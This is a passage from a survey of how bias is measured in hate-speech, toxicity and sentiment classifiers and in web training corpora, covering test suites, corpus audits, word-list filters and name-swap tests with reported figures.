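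Röttger and colleagues stress that HateCheck can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but that a good result does not show the classifier works well. The suite contains no conversations, few slurs and no examples about people who belong to two of the targeted groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten other languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. It therefore cannot detect when a classifier mistakes reclaimed slurs for hate, which is one of the errors that hurt the targeted groups most.

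The test suites work on any program that returns a label, including large language models. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied this kind of test to ChatGPT. If a chatbot answers "hateful" or "not hateful" without a score, researchers can't calculate AUC and can use only error rates and changes of label. The results are at least as uncertain as those for older classifiers. For example, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that GLM had a false positive rate of 10.4% for statements about Black people. That rate is based on 13 errors in about 125 statements, so its 95% interval is roughly 6% to 17%. The true rate is probably still higher than the rates for the other groups, but those are uncertain too.

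Real comments are harder to use because somebody has to determine which groups they mention. Borkan and colleagues paid raters to do this for Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million online comments. All have toxicity labels, and about 450,000 also have identity labels. Raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list that covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. They could therefore mark a comment about "same-sex marriage" as concerning gay people, a reference that a search for identity terms would miss.

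| Group mentioned | Comments | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Gay and lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

The team used a model to preselect some of the comments for identity labelling, so these shares may not match those on a real website. The labels record whom a comment is about, not who wrote it, so they cannot be used to test whether a classifier treats some authors worse than others.

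In one team's tests, Perspective showed more bias on real comments than on templates, although the groups with the worst results were largely the same. Other tests have given conflicting results. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) measured the false positive rate of a BERT hate-speech classifier before and after changing its training data. The rate fell from 24% to 8% on HateCheck but rose from 36% to 43% on real tweets containing identity terms.

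## What counts of the training text show

The measures described so far require a trained classifier, but researchers can also look for bias and offensive material in the text from which a classifier or its pretrained model learns. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, the web archive where De-Arteaga and colleagues found their biographies. A single snapshot from late 2020 holds 2.6 billion web pages. That is too many to read, so researchers use automatic detectors to count such material, and the detectors' mistakes end up in the counts.

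### Hateful and sexual pages in Common Crawl

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files in that snapshot and kept 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They searched these pages for hate speech in three ways. A list of terms from Hatebase, a database of hateful vocabulary, flagged 6.4% of the pages. HateSonar, an older type of classifier trained on tweets and forum posts, flagged 4.0%. Delimit, a BERT model trained on posts from Twitter and Reddit, flagged 5.2%.

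The totals are similar, but the detectors often picked out different pages. The word list found racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, while many of Delimit's pages were pornographic sites that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page only if it contained at least three listed terms, because word lists produce many false positives. The share would have been 17.8% with a cut-off of one term and 1.2% with a cut-off of ten. For sexual content they had only a word list, which matched 2.4% of pages at least once and 0.7% at least ten times.

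They give no error rates for any of these detectors on web pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a later audit by a team at Microsoft, does report error rates, along with a much lower figure for hate. The team used GPT-4 Omni, a large language model, to label three million pages. A third came from Common Crawl and the rest from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections of web text used to train language models. The prompt told the model to separate pages that promote something harmful from pages that only discuss it, such as news reports.

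| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Discuss hate or violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Harmful sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Harmful content of any of five kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The other three kinds are ideological harm (which includes misinformation), illegal activities and self-harm.

The 2021 figures for hate are 20 to 30 times as high as the 0.2% here. The pages and definitions differ, so the two audits need not agree. Some of the difference probably comes from pages that discuss hate, which outnumber pages that promote it by six to one in Common Crawl. But together they make up only 1.4% of pages, far below the lowest 2021 figure. HateSonar and Delimit were also trained on short posts, and a long web page gives a detector many more chances to find something that looks hateful.

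Mendu and colleagues tested their own detector on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. For hate and violence its precision was 0.73 and its recall, the share of such pages that it found, was 0.61. These figures can in principle correct a count:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall = 0.2% × 0.73 / 0.61 ≈ 0.24%.

The correction is small, but it wrongly assumes that the detector is as precise on ordinary pages as it was in the test. The test set contained 43 pages promoting hate or violence, so the published figures imply about 10 false alarms among the other 448 pages, or roughly 2%. At that rate the detector would have flagged at least 2% of Common Crawl, but it flagged only 0.2%. Most of the test pages came from a pool that an earlier prompt had selected as possibly harmful, so they were much harder to classify than ordinary pages. The detector's precision on ordinary pages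 is therefore unknown, and one false alarm per thousand pages would account for half of the pages it flagged.

### Why long documents look worse

For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten complete corpora for offensive language, using a word list and a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. In C4, the classifier flagged 5.75% of documents and the word list flagged 0.01%. C4's creators had already deleted pages containing words from a similar list, so few matches remained.

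By the word list, the most toxic of the ten corpora is peS2o, a collection of academic papers, with 17% of its documents flagged. The classifier flagged 9.6% of them, more than in C4. Part of the explanation is length. A document counts as toxic if the detector flags anything in it, even one sentence. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand. The median C4 document has 227 tokens (words and punctuation marks), or about 11 sentences of 20 tokens, and the median paper in peS2o has 4,582 tokens, or about 229 sentences. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

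1 − 0.999¹¹ ≈ 1% for the web page and 1 − 0.999²²⁹ ≈ 20% for the paper.

So a share of toxic documents says little unless the documents being compared are of similar length.

A search index avoids this problem but does not produce a share. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text and searched it for lists of slurs and curses. The 53 German entries averaged 7,590 exact-phrase hits each. This average may be too low, because their search program stops counting at 10,000 hits by default and none of their averages exceeds that number. The top hits for "halt die Fresse", a rude way of saying "shut up", include a translation page and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. The index makes such pages easy to find, and reading them is often more informative than the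 count.

### Amazon and Yelp reviews

Researchers have studied product data much less. When Mishra, Mishra and Rathee wrote *Examining the Presence of Gender Bias in Customer Reviews Using Word Embedding* (2019), they knew of virtually no earlier work on bias in reviews. They collected 7.9 million Amazon reviews of film DVDs and 3.4 million Yelp reviews of restaurants, and used GloVe, a method for learning embeddings, to turn each word into a list of 200 numbers.

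The cosine of the angle between two words' lists measures how similar the lists are, from −1 to 1. Mishra and colleagues adapted a test that compares such similarities. For each male or female word w, it calculates

s(w) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words.

The effect size is then

d = (average s for male words − average s for female words) / standard deviation of s over all these words.

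A positive d means the male words are closer than the female words to words such as "loyal" and "sensible", relative to words such as "fickle" and "impulsive". With equal numbers of male and female words, d cannot exceed 2. The researchers ran the test with first names and with words such as "he" and "she". They then repeated it with career and family words in place of the positive and negative words.

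| Comparison | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Names, career and family | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Names, positive and negative | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| "He", "she" and similar, career and family | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| "He", "she" and similar, positive and negative | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| Flowers and bugs, positive and negative | 0.58 | 0.65 |

All the gender results except the 0.30 are statistically significant. The last row is a check that the embeddings had captured ordinary meanings, and most of the gender effects are larger than the effect in that row. Because d divides by the spread among the words, a small but consistent difference can produce a high value, so the larger effects do not mean that reviewers associate women with fickleness more strongly than bugs with filth. In the Amazon reviews, "he" and similar words were closer than "she" and similar words to both career and family words, but the gap was wider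 for careers.

Film reviews also describe characters and plots, so some of these associations may come from the films. A classifier that uses these embeddings would start with the associations whatever their source, but Mishra and colleagues did not train one. Their results also provide no direct evidence about shop listings and product descriptions, which sellers write for a different purpose.

Elazar and colleagues examined ten corpora, one of which gives a rough idea of how much offensive wording shop text contains. LAION-2B-en contains 2.3 billion image captions, and its most common sources include Shopify, Amazon and eBay. Their classifier flagged only 1.1% of the captions as toxic, the lowest share in any of the corpora, but the median caption has only ten tokens. Per million tokens, the captions contain about 855 offensive terms that do not refer to a minority and 91 possibly offensive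 terms that do, both the highest rates of the ten. The rates are 458 and 19 in OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The captions also come from many sites that are not shops, so these figures do not directly measure offensive wording in product listings. They do suggest that shop text could contain a good deal of offensive vocabulary even if few individual listings look toxic.

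### How a data filter works

Developers of language models know that web text contains offensive material, and many of them filter it before training. They choose a list of banned websites, a list of banned words or a classifier, and a program uses it to score every page. The score may be the number of banned words or the classifier's estimate that the page is toxic. The program then drops every page on the wrong side of a cut-off. Some filters drop single sentences instead of pages.

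Quality filters use the same procedure to identify good writing. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compares seven filters, including a reconstruction of a type that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a classifier to distinguish 50,000 Wikipedia documents from 50,000 random Common Crawl documents, then dropped documents that looked too little like Wikipedia. The training data had no labels for hateful content.

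A filter of this kind is itself a text classifier and can make the same errors as the classifiers trained on its output. It is also harder to check, because most developers no longer publish their filtering code or results, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's review of 55 technical reports on language models.

C4 is an exception because its filters are public, so researchers could rebuild the corpus without one of them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without its word-list filter, which removes any page containing even one listed word. The list, originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene words, includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

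The list reduced C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those kept, as one would expect when one listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

Many of the pages the list removed were harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list also left a good deal of offensive text in C4, and it removed obscenity far more thoroughly than slurs. Elazar and colleagues found only 47 uses of offensive terms unrelated to minorities in the whole dataset, but 158,000 uses of possibly offensive terms for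 minorities.

### Whose text the filters remove

Dodge and colleagues found that the list was more likely to remove pages containing words for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", than pages containing the other identity terms they checked. They read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

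A program labelled each page with its most likely dialect of English. It had been trained on 60 million tweets to detect how vocabulary varies with the ethnic make-up of American neighbourhoods. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These labels are also uncertain, because web pages differ from tweets and the program cannot determine who wrote them. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

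The word list, though, had less effect on the amount of African American English in C4 than the other filters and the choice of pages to crawl. Pages in that dialect make up 0.07% of C4, or roughly 255,000 documents. If the list removed 42%, there were about 440,000 before, which is still only 0.11% of the larger corpus. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such a corpus to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, and they advise against using word lists to filter web text.

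In samples of about 100,000 documents from Common Crawl, Stranisci and Hardmeier identified mentions of people who have Wikipedia pages and recorded which mentions each filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" groups cover people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
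|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

Word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but with Perspective there was hardly any difference. One reason is pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, but it was not in the top five for Western women in the unfiltered text. A developer may well want to remove those pages. Other removals are mistakes. For example, "married to" was one of the five Hatebase entries that matched most often.

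The quality filter in the last row removed men more often, and far more people altogether, but it was ineffective against hate. It kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a slightly larger share of the text afterwards. A filter based on similarity to OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, which raised their share by about a quarter.

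Luccioni and Viviano had found the same weakness. They divided their pages into thirds according to how well a language model trained on good text could predict them. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the most predictable third and 1.98% of the least predictable. Delimit detected hate speech in 5.8% and 5.7% of pages in those thirds, respectively. A filter that measures only fluency therefore cannot separate hateful pages from the rest.

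Some developers prefer to label pages and leave them in. *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages, uses a list of 3.5 million internet domains marked as adult. Because the list has false positives, the corpus keeps pages from these domains with a warning and lets users decide whether to remove them.

### Old newspapers

Detectors that learned from recent web text do even worse on historical text. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found this while preparing Common Corpus, a collection of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. Their paper, *Toxicity of the Commons*, reports that an existing toxicity classifier gave high scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists failed for a different reason, since in one set of old newspapers "bitch" always meant a female dog or another animal.

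Scanned books are also harder to filter because the software that turns page images into text misreads letters, and a toxicity classifier trained on clean text has not learned to handle the resulting misspellings. False positives do more harm than they would with web pages, since there are far fewer digitised old books to replace what a filter removes.

Arnett and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier, Celadon, on historical text. The language model Llama 3.1 scored two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice, and the researchers trained Celadon on about 640,000 of these. Celadon fits the period better, but it depends on Llama's scores, and the researchers had only 15 human-labelled passages to check those scores against. Llama tended to score any description of a violent event above zero. The researchers plan to keep mildly toxic passages with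 a warning and to have the worst ones rewritten instead of deleted.

### From a corpus to a model's behaviour

Web pages in Common Crawl lack the labels that a classifier learns to predict. Dixon and colleagues could compare how often "gay" occurred in toxic comments and in all comments because raters had judged each one. A count of slurs in C4 does not allow this comparison or show whether the slurs will do harm. A toxicity classifier has to recognize slurs, and Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work in which filtering toxic text out of the training data made language models worse at classifying toxicity.

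Counts of associations come closer to what a model might learn, but the results depend on the counting method. Elazar and colleagues averaged the sentiment of whole sentences containing words for religions, genders and races. Most averages were neutral or slightly positive, but the average for "black" was lower in every corpus. An earlier analysis of one of these corpora used only the words that occurred most often alongside each term, and found most terms slightly negative.

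Dodge and colleagues compared an association in C4 with the behaviour of a model. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on one trained on C4, 294,000 questions in which it had to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities that the model most favoured, and "Arab" was among those it most disfavoured. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera.

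The model's preference is in the same direction as the gap in C4, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. UnifiedQA was also trained on sets of questions and answers, which may be the source of the preference. Testing for a causal link would require changing the training text, retraining the model and checking whether the preference changes.

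## Tests that change one word

A swap test replaces one name or identity term in a text and compares the classifier's scores for the two versions. Since nothing else changes, any difference in score must come from the new word. This is much easier than retraining the model, which takes time and requires access to its training text. A swap test cannot show where the classifier learned to treat the two words differently, but it works on commercial classifiers whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

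### A classifier made from web text and a review word list

Robyn Speer wrote a tutorial in 2017 to show how easily such differences arise. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* builds a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is, from popular parts that anyone can download. Speer took GloVe embeddings of 1.9 million words, learned from Common Crawl, and a list of positive and negative words that came out of Minqing Hu and Bing Liu's research on customer reviews. A simple classifier learned from the embeddings of 90% of the listed words, and it judged 95% of the remaining words correctly. It can also score words that are not on the list:

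score = log P(positive) − log P(negative).

A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores. "This example is pretty cool" scored 3.89 and "meh, this example sucks" scored −1.18. Speer then tried sentences that express no opinion.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
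| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Speer had met the same problem while analysing restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants ended up with lower scores for no good reason.

The classifier averages word scores, so the names differ by more than the sentences do. The sentences with "Emily" and "Shaniqua" differ by 2.70 and have four words each, so the names themselves must differ by 10.8, about the distance between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0). The effect is smaller in longer texts, and swapping the two names in a 40-word review would change its score by only 0.27.

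Two names are too few to establish a pattern, so Speer scored 153 first names typical of white, black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim people, mostly from an American perspective. Speer admits that the last list mixes religion and ethnicity. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 13.04. If the groups did not differ, a value that high would turn up about once in eight million tries. But group accounted for only 21% of the variation in the scores. The rest was between names in the same group, so a striking pair like Emily and Shaniqua is a poor guide to the average difference.

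Speer repeated the test with other embeddings and kept everything else the same.

| Embeddings | Accuracy on held-out words | F |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, from Common Crawl | 95.0% | 13.04 |
| word2vec, from Google News | 94.3% | 15.57 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.81 |

Training on news text instead of web text did not reduce the bias. Numberbatch, Speer's own project, includes a step that removes some racist and sexist associations. Using Numberbatch reduced F by more than two-thirds, though a smaller difference between the groups remained. Accuracy also rose, and Speer concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and reducing bias.

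Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned this demonstration into a measure. They train a classifier on the same word list, calculate the probability that each identity term is negative, and scale these probabilities so that they add up to 1. With pᵢ for the share of term i and t for the number of terms, the measure is

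RNSB = Σᵢ pᵢ log(t pᵢ),

which is zero when all the terms get the same share. For nationalities it was 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with word2vec and 0.01 with ConceptNet's embeddings. Word2vec therefore looks much less biased than GloVe here, although it did worse on Speer's names. The ranking evidently depends on which words the tester swaps. Sweeney and Najafian also attribute ConceptNet's good result to its mixture of curated sources, whereas Speer emphasises the removal step. Comparing finished embeddings cannot settle this, because they differ in both respects.

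### 219 sentiment systems

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested 219 systems that fifty teams had submitted to a contest on emotion in tweets. Unlike Speer's deliberately simple classifier, these were serious attempts at the task. Each system gave a score from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or how positive the writer felt. The teams also had to score a second set of 8,640 sentences without knowing what it was for. These sentences came from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", filled with African American names, European American names, or pairs like "my mom" and "my dad".

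More than 75% of the systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender or race. When they rated how positive the writer felt, 29 of 36 systems gave lower scores to sentences with African American names, four gave higher scores and three showed no significant difference. Most systems also gave sentences with those names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness. The differences were small, averaging 0.03 or less for gender and about 0.01 for race. The largest difference for any pair of sentences was 0.34.

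A system could pass this test if its scores changed in inconsistent directions. When rating anger, the systems with no significant gender bias changed their scores by about 0.04 when the gender changed, sometimes up and sometimes down. Those with a significant bias typically changed their scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, but more consistently in one direction. Many of the systems that passed were also poor at rating real tweets.

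Kiritchenko and Mohammad also built a basic classifier that used only the contest's training tweets, without embeddings or word lists. Its scores varied by less than 0.002 between the races. Much of the racial bias in the other systems may therefore have come from their embeddings and word lists, though the basic classifier may simply have seen too few of the names to learn anything about them.

### Age

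These tests can also use real sentences instead of templates. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers and changed "old" to "young" in sentences such as "it is not old folks who should be ashamed". They ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools, which labelled each one positive, neutral or negative.

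Their main result is that sentences with "young" were 66% more likely to be labelled positive, with a 95% interval of 30% to 111%. They found no significant change in negative labels. The 66% applies only to tools that look words up in a list, because their statistical model has a separate adjustment for tools that learned from labelled text. That adjustment multiplies 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or no effect on average. When the researchers examined the tools one at a time, only four of the 15 gave significantly more positive labels to sentences with "young".

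A trained classifier can have an age bias. Díaz and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on more than a million tweets and tested it on 169 blog sentences. It labelled 23 more of the sentences positive when "old" was changed to "young".

### Newer classifiers and embedding models

Mark Liberman repeated Speer's food test for Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), using a DistilBERT sentiment model that users had downloaded 3.7 million times in the previous month. The model rated Indian food 0.86 positive, but Polish, Tunisian and Cantonese food at least 0.96 negative. Liberman saw little improvement since 2017. Barbecue scored about as badly as Polish food, and "Let's go eat babies" was rated 0.97 positive, so at least some of these errors come from unreliability rather than prejudice about nationalities.

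*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) tested widely used classifiers on real tweets, swapping in names linked to different countries. Certain country names changed hate-speech predictions by up to 23% and predictions of negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%, though effects this large were not typical.

Names can strongly affect how current embedding models represent whole passages. *What is in a name?* (2025) compares short stories using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. A story with the opposite meaning but the same character name had a similarity of 0.826 to the original, while the same story with different names had a similarity of 0.755. The larger version of the model showed the same problem. This shows that the embeddings are sensitive to names in general, which is different from a bias against one group's names.

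The result of a gender test can depend on which gendered words it uses. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models on a list of occupations. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" was closer to "girl" than to "boy", but closer to "man" than to "woman". Meta's Llama 2 associated every occupation on the list more strongly with the female words. The study did not train a classifier on the embeddings, so it does not show how these associations would affect a classifier's output.

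### Language models as classifiers

Language models can change their answers after almost any edit, so a changed answer after a gender swap does not by itself show gender bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only reworded a sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers.

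Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, ran a similar check on 11 models. They wrote short cases from ten fields, including content moderation and customer service, and asked for a decision such as whether to remove a post. Swapping names or other signs of identity changed 2.2% of the decisions. Changing the punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym changed about 5%, so the identity swaps had no detectable effect of their own. Changing the prestige of a source, such as replacing a Harvard study with one from a community college, had more effect, altering 5.8% of decisions. But each model was tested on only ten cases for each field and type of swap, so the test might well miss a serious bias in a model's content moderation.

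*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, from November 2026, provides the best recent swap-test evidence of bias. It tests four language models on 325 hateful templates from HateCheck, each filled with the names of seven groups in turn. Changing the group changed the verdict on 10.5% of the templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. For example, Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about every other group. Instability alone is a poor explanation, because a model that reacts to any change of wording should make mistakes about all seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless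 texts) above 95%, which alone would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers also prompted the models to explain their verdicts. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as not being about a group. When Hy4 flagged the same words about others, its explanation cited group membership. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but they fit the pattern. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

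By contrast, most of the differences in false positives disappeared once the sentences were identical. The researchers attribute these differences to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

### What else changes with the word

A swap test shows that changing a word changed the score, but the two words may differ in several ways. "Emily" and "Shaniqua" differ in how common they are and in the age, social class and ethnicity they suggest. Yang and colleagues call this a compound treatment, meaning that the tester wants to change one attribute but inevitably changes others. Using many names, as Speer did, averages out the quirks of individual names, but not traits that most names in a group share, such as being rare in the training text.

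Some swaps also change the meaning. In a second experiment, Díaz and colleagues used embeddings to find "older" and "younger" versions of common adjectives. For "stubborn" they got "obstinate" and "courageous", which a good sentiment classifier should score differently.

Templates that name a person's race may make a model look biased against a group merely because people rarely name that group. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, put words for race into template sentences and tested ten models that they had fine-tuned for sentiment. On one set of templates, most of the models misread positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences were about white people than when they were about other groups. The researchers doubt that this is real prejudice. American writers often mention that someone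 is Black but seldom that someone is white, so "a White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase, and models may make more mistakes on unusual text. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly.

One response is to write more natural sentences. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) use a language model to do this. The tester names a type of bias and the groups, and the model lists stereotypes, writes sentences around them and swaps the group. It then varies the vocabulary and grammar. The researchers report that the varied sentences revealed biases that the first versions had missed. But they count a classifier as biased if it gives the two sentences of a pair different labels. Yang and colleagues found that harmless rewording can also change a label, so the more varied sentences need the same comparison with harmless edits.

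Defenders of swap tests can also point to differences found with the real blog posts and tweets used by Díaz and colleagues and by Barriere and Cifuentes. Artificial sentences have an advantage over real ones because their wording can be kept identical. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* used identical wording to distinguish a real gap for women from a false positive gap that came mostly from the choice of test cases.

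### When a small change matters

Yang and colleagues also tested for gender bias by asking Qwen3-32B, a language model, whether the subject of a biography from *Bias in Bios* was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by 39%. This effect was far too consistent to be chance. But the model usually gave one answer such a high probability that its answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

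Kiritchenko and Mohammad's finding supports the objection that swapping a word can shift scores while barely changing decisions. They reply that their test changed only one word, while a longer text may contain several words that indicate gender, and that the consequences depend on the application. The first point does not always hold for a classifier that averages over words, like Speer's, because extra gendered words add to the effect only if they make up a larger share of the text. The second point is stronger, because a shift of 0.03 seldom changes a yes-or-no decision but can reorder a list of candidates or comments with similar scores.

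Many decisions also fall close to the cut-off, so a small change in score can reverse them. When Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns with the names of controversial public figures, the toxicity score of a comment varied by 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its sentiment score by 0.36 to 0.42 on a scale twice as long. Those ranges depend on the most extreme names. Averaged over all the Reddit comments, no name raised the toxicity score by much more than 0.03. Yet of the comments that the classifier flagged with the pronoun, the name or both, it flagged between 10% and 40% with only one of the two, depending on the cut-off.

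## Errors by group on real text and purchase records

In a swap test, at least one version of each text is artificial. Researchers can also run a classifier on what people wrote or bought and count its errors separately for each group. These counts reflect every difference between the groups' texts, not just one word, but that makes it harder to tell what caused a gap.

De-Arteaga and colleagues did both with their web biographies. For the swap test, they removed first names and exchanged words such as "he" and "she". This changed the predicted occupation in 5.5% of cases for a bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% for a classifier that averaged embeddings, and 4.6% for a neural network. Some of the changes follow familiar stereotypes. Of the female rappers that the bag-of-words classifier identified correctly only after the swap, it had originally classified 14.7% as models.

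### Occupations and their gender balance

De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the equal-opportunity gap for each of the 28 occupations on the unaltered biographies. The classifiers tended to recognise the minority gender in an occupation less often than the majority gender. The correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network, so using a more sophisticated model made little difference.

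Training for accuracy encourages this, as it did with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments. If few surgeons are women, the word "she" is evidence against "surgeon". De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use gender to separate occupations that are otherwise described similarly, such as physician and surgeon. But some gaps remained after they deleted the gendered words, perhaps because men and women describe themselves differently or specialise in different branches of the same occupation.

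The gap makes an existing imbalance worse whenever the smaller group is also the one the classifier recognises less often. If women make up a share π of an occupation, then among the people whom the classifier recognises

women / men = π/(1 − π) × TPR(women)/TPR(men).

For surgeons, the last factor is 54.5/71, or about 0.77. The test set has 17 female surgeons for every 100 male ones, and among the surgeons the classifier identifies correctly, there are 13 women for every 100 men. This is the fall in the share of women from 14.6% to 11.6% described earlier.

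The imbalance grows if people have to pass such a classifier repeatedly. With the factor fixed at 0.77, the 17 women per 100 men would fall to 10 after two rounds and to fewer than 5 after five. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds with their neural network, letting the gap depend on the current gender balance, and the imbalances kept growing. Their simulation shows a risk but is not a forecast, because it assumes that no new candidates arrive and that only the classifier decides who stays. The classifier also stays the same throughout, unlike in experiments that repeatedly train models on generated biographies.

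### Reviews and posts by men and women

With product data, men are often the group that fares worse. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, collected TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants in England by UK residents. He inferred each reviewer's gender from their first name and trained classifiers to predict the rating from the text. Every dataset had equal numbers of reviews at each of the five ratings, so neither gender's reviews could be easier to classify just because they were more often positive.

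For three-star hotels, a classifier trained on 4,000 reviews by men and women predicted ratings that correlated with the real ones at about 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.76 for men's. The gap is small, but it appeared for restaurants and for each set of hotels, whether the training reviews came from women, men or both, with one slight exception among the many comparisons.

A shortage of training reviews by men therefore cannot explain the lower accuracy on men's reviews. When the number of examples was fixed, training on men's reviews alone often improved results on men's reviews, but doubling the training set with reviews by both genders always improved them more. In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), a companion study of a tool that looks words up in a list, Thelwall concludes that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit.

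His method of matching names to gender excluded about 70% of reviewers, including many who used pseudonyms, and he tested reviews from only one country. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that avoids guessing gender. It used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people write about their feelings. The 146,883 users who wrote the posts had stated their own gender and tagged each post with a mood, such as "lonely" or "excited".

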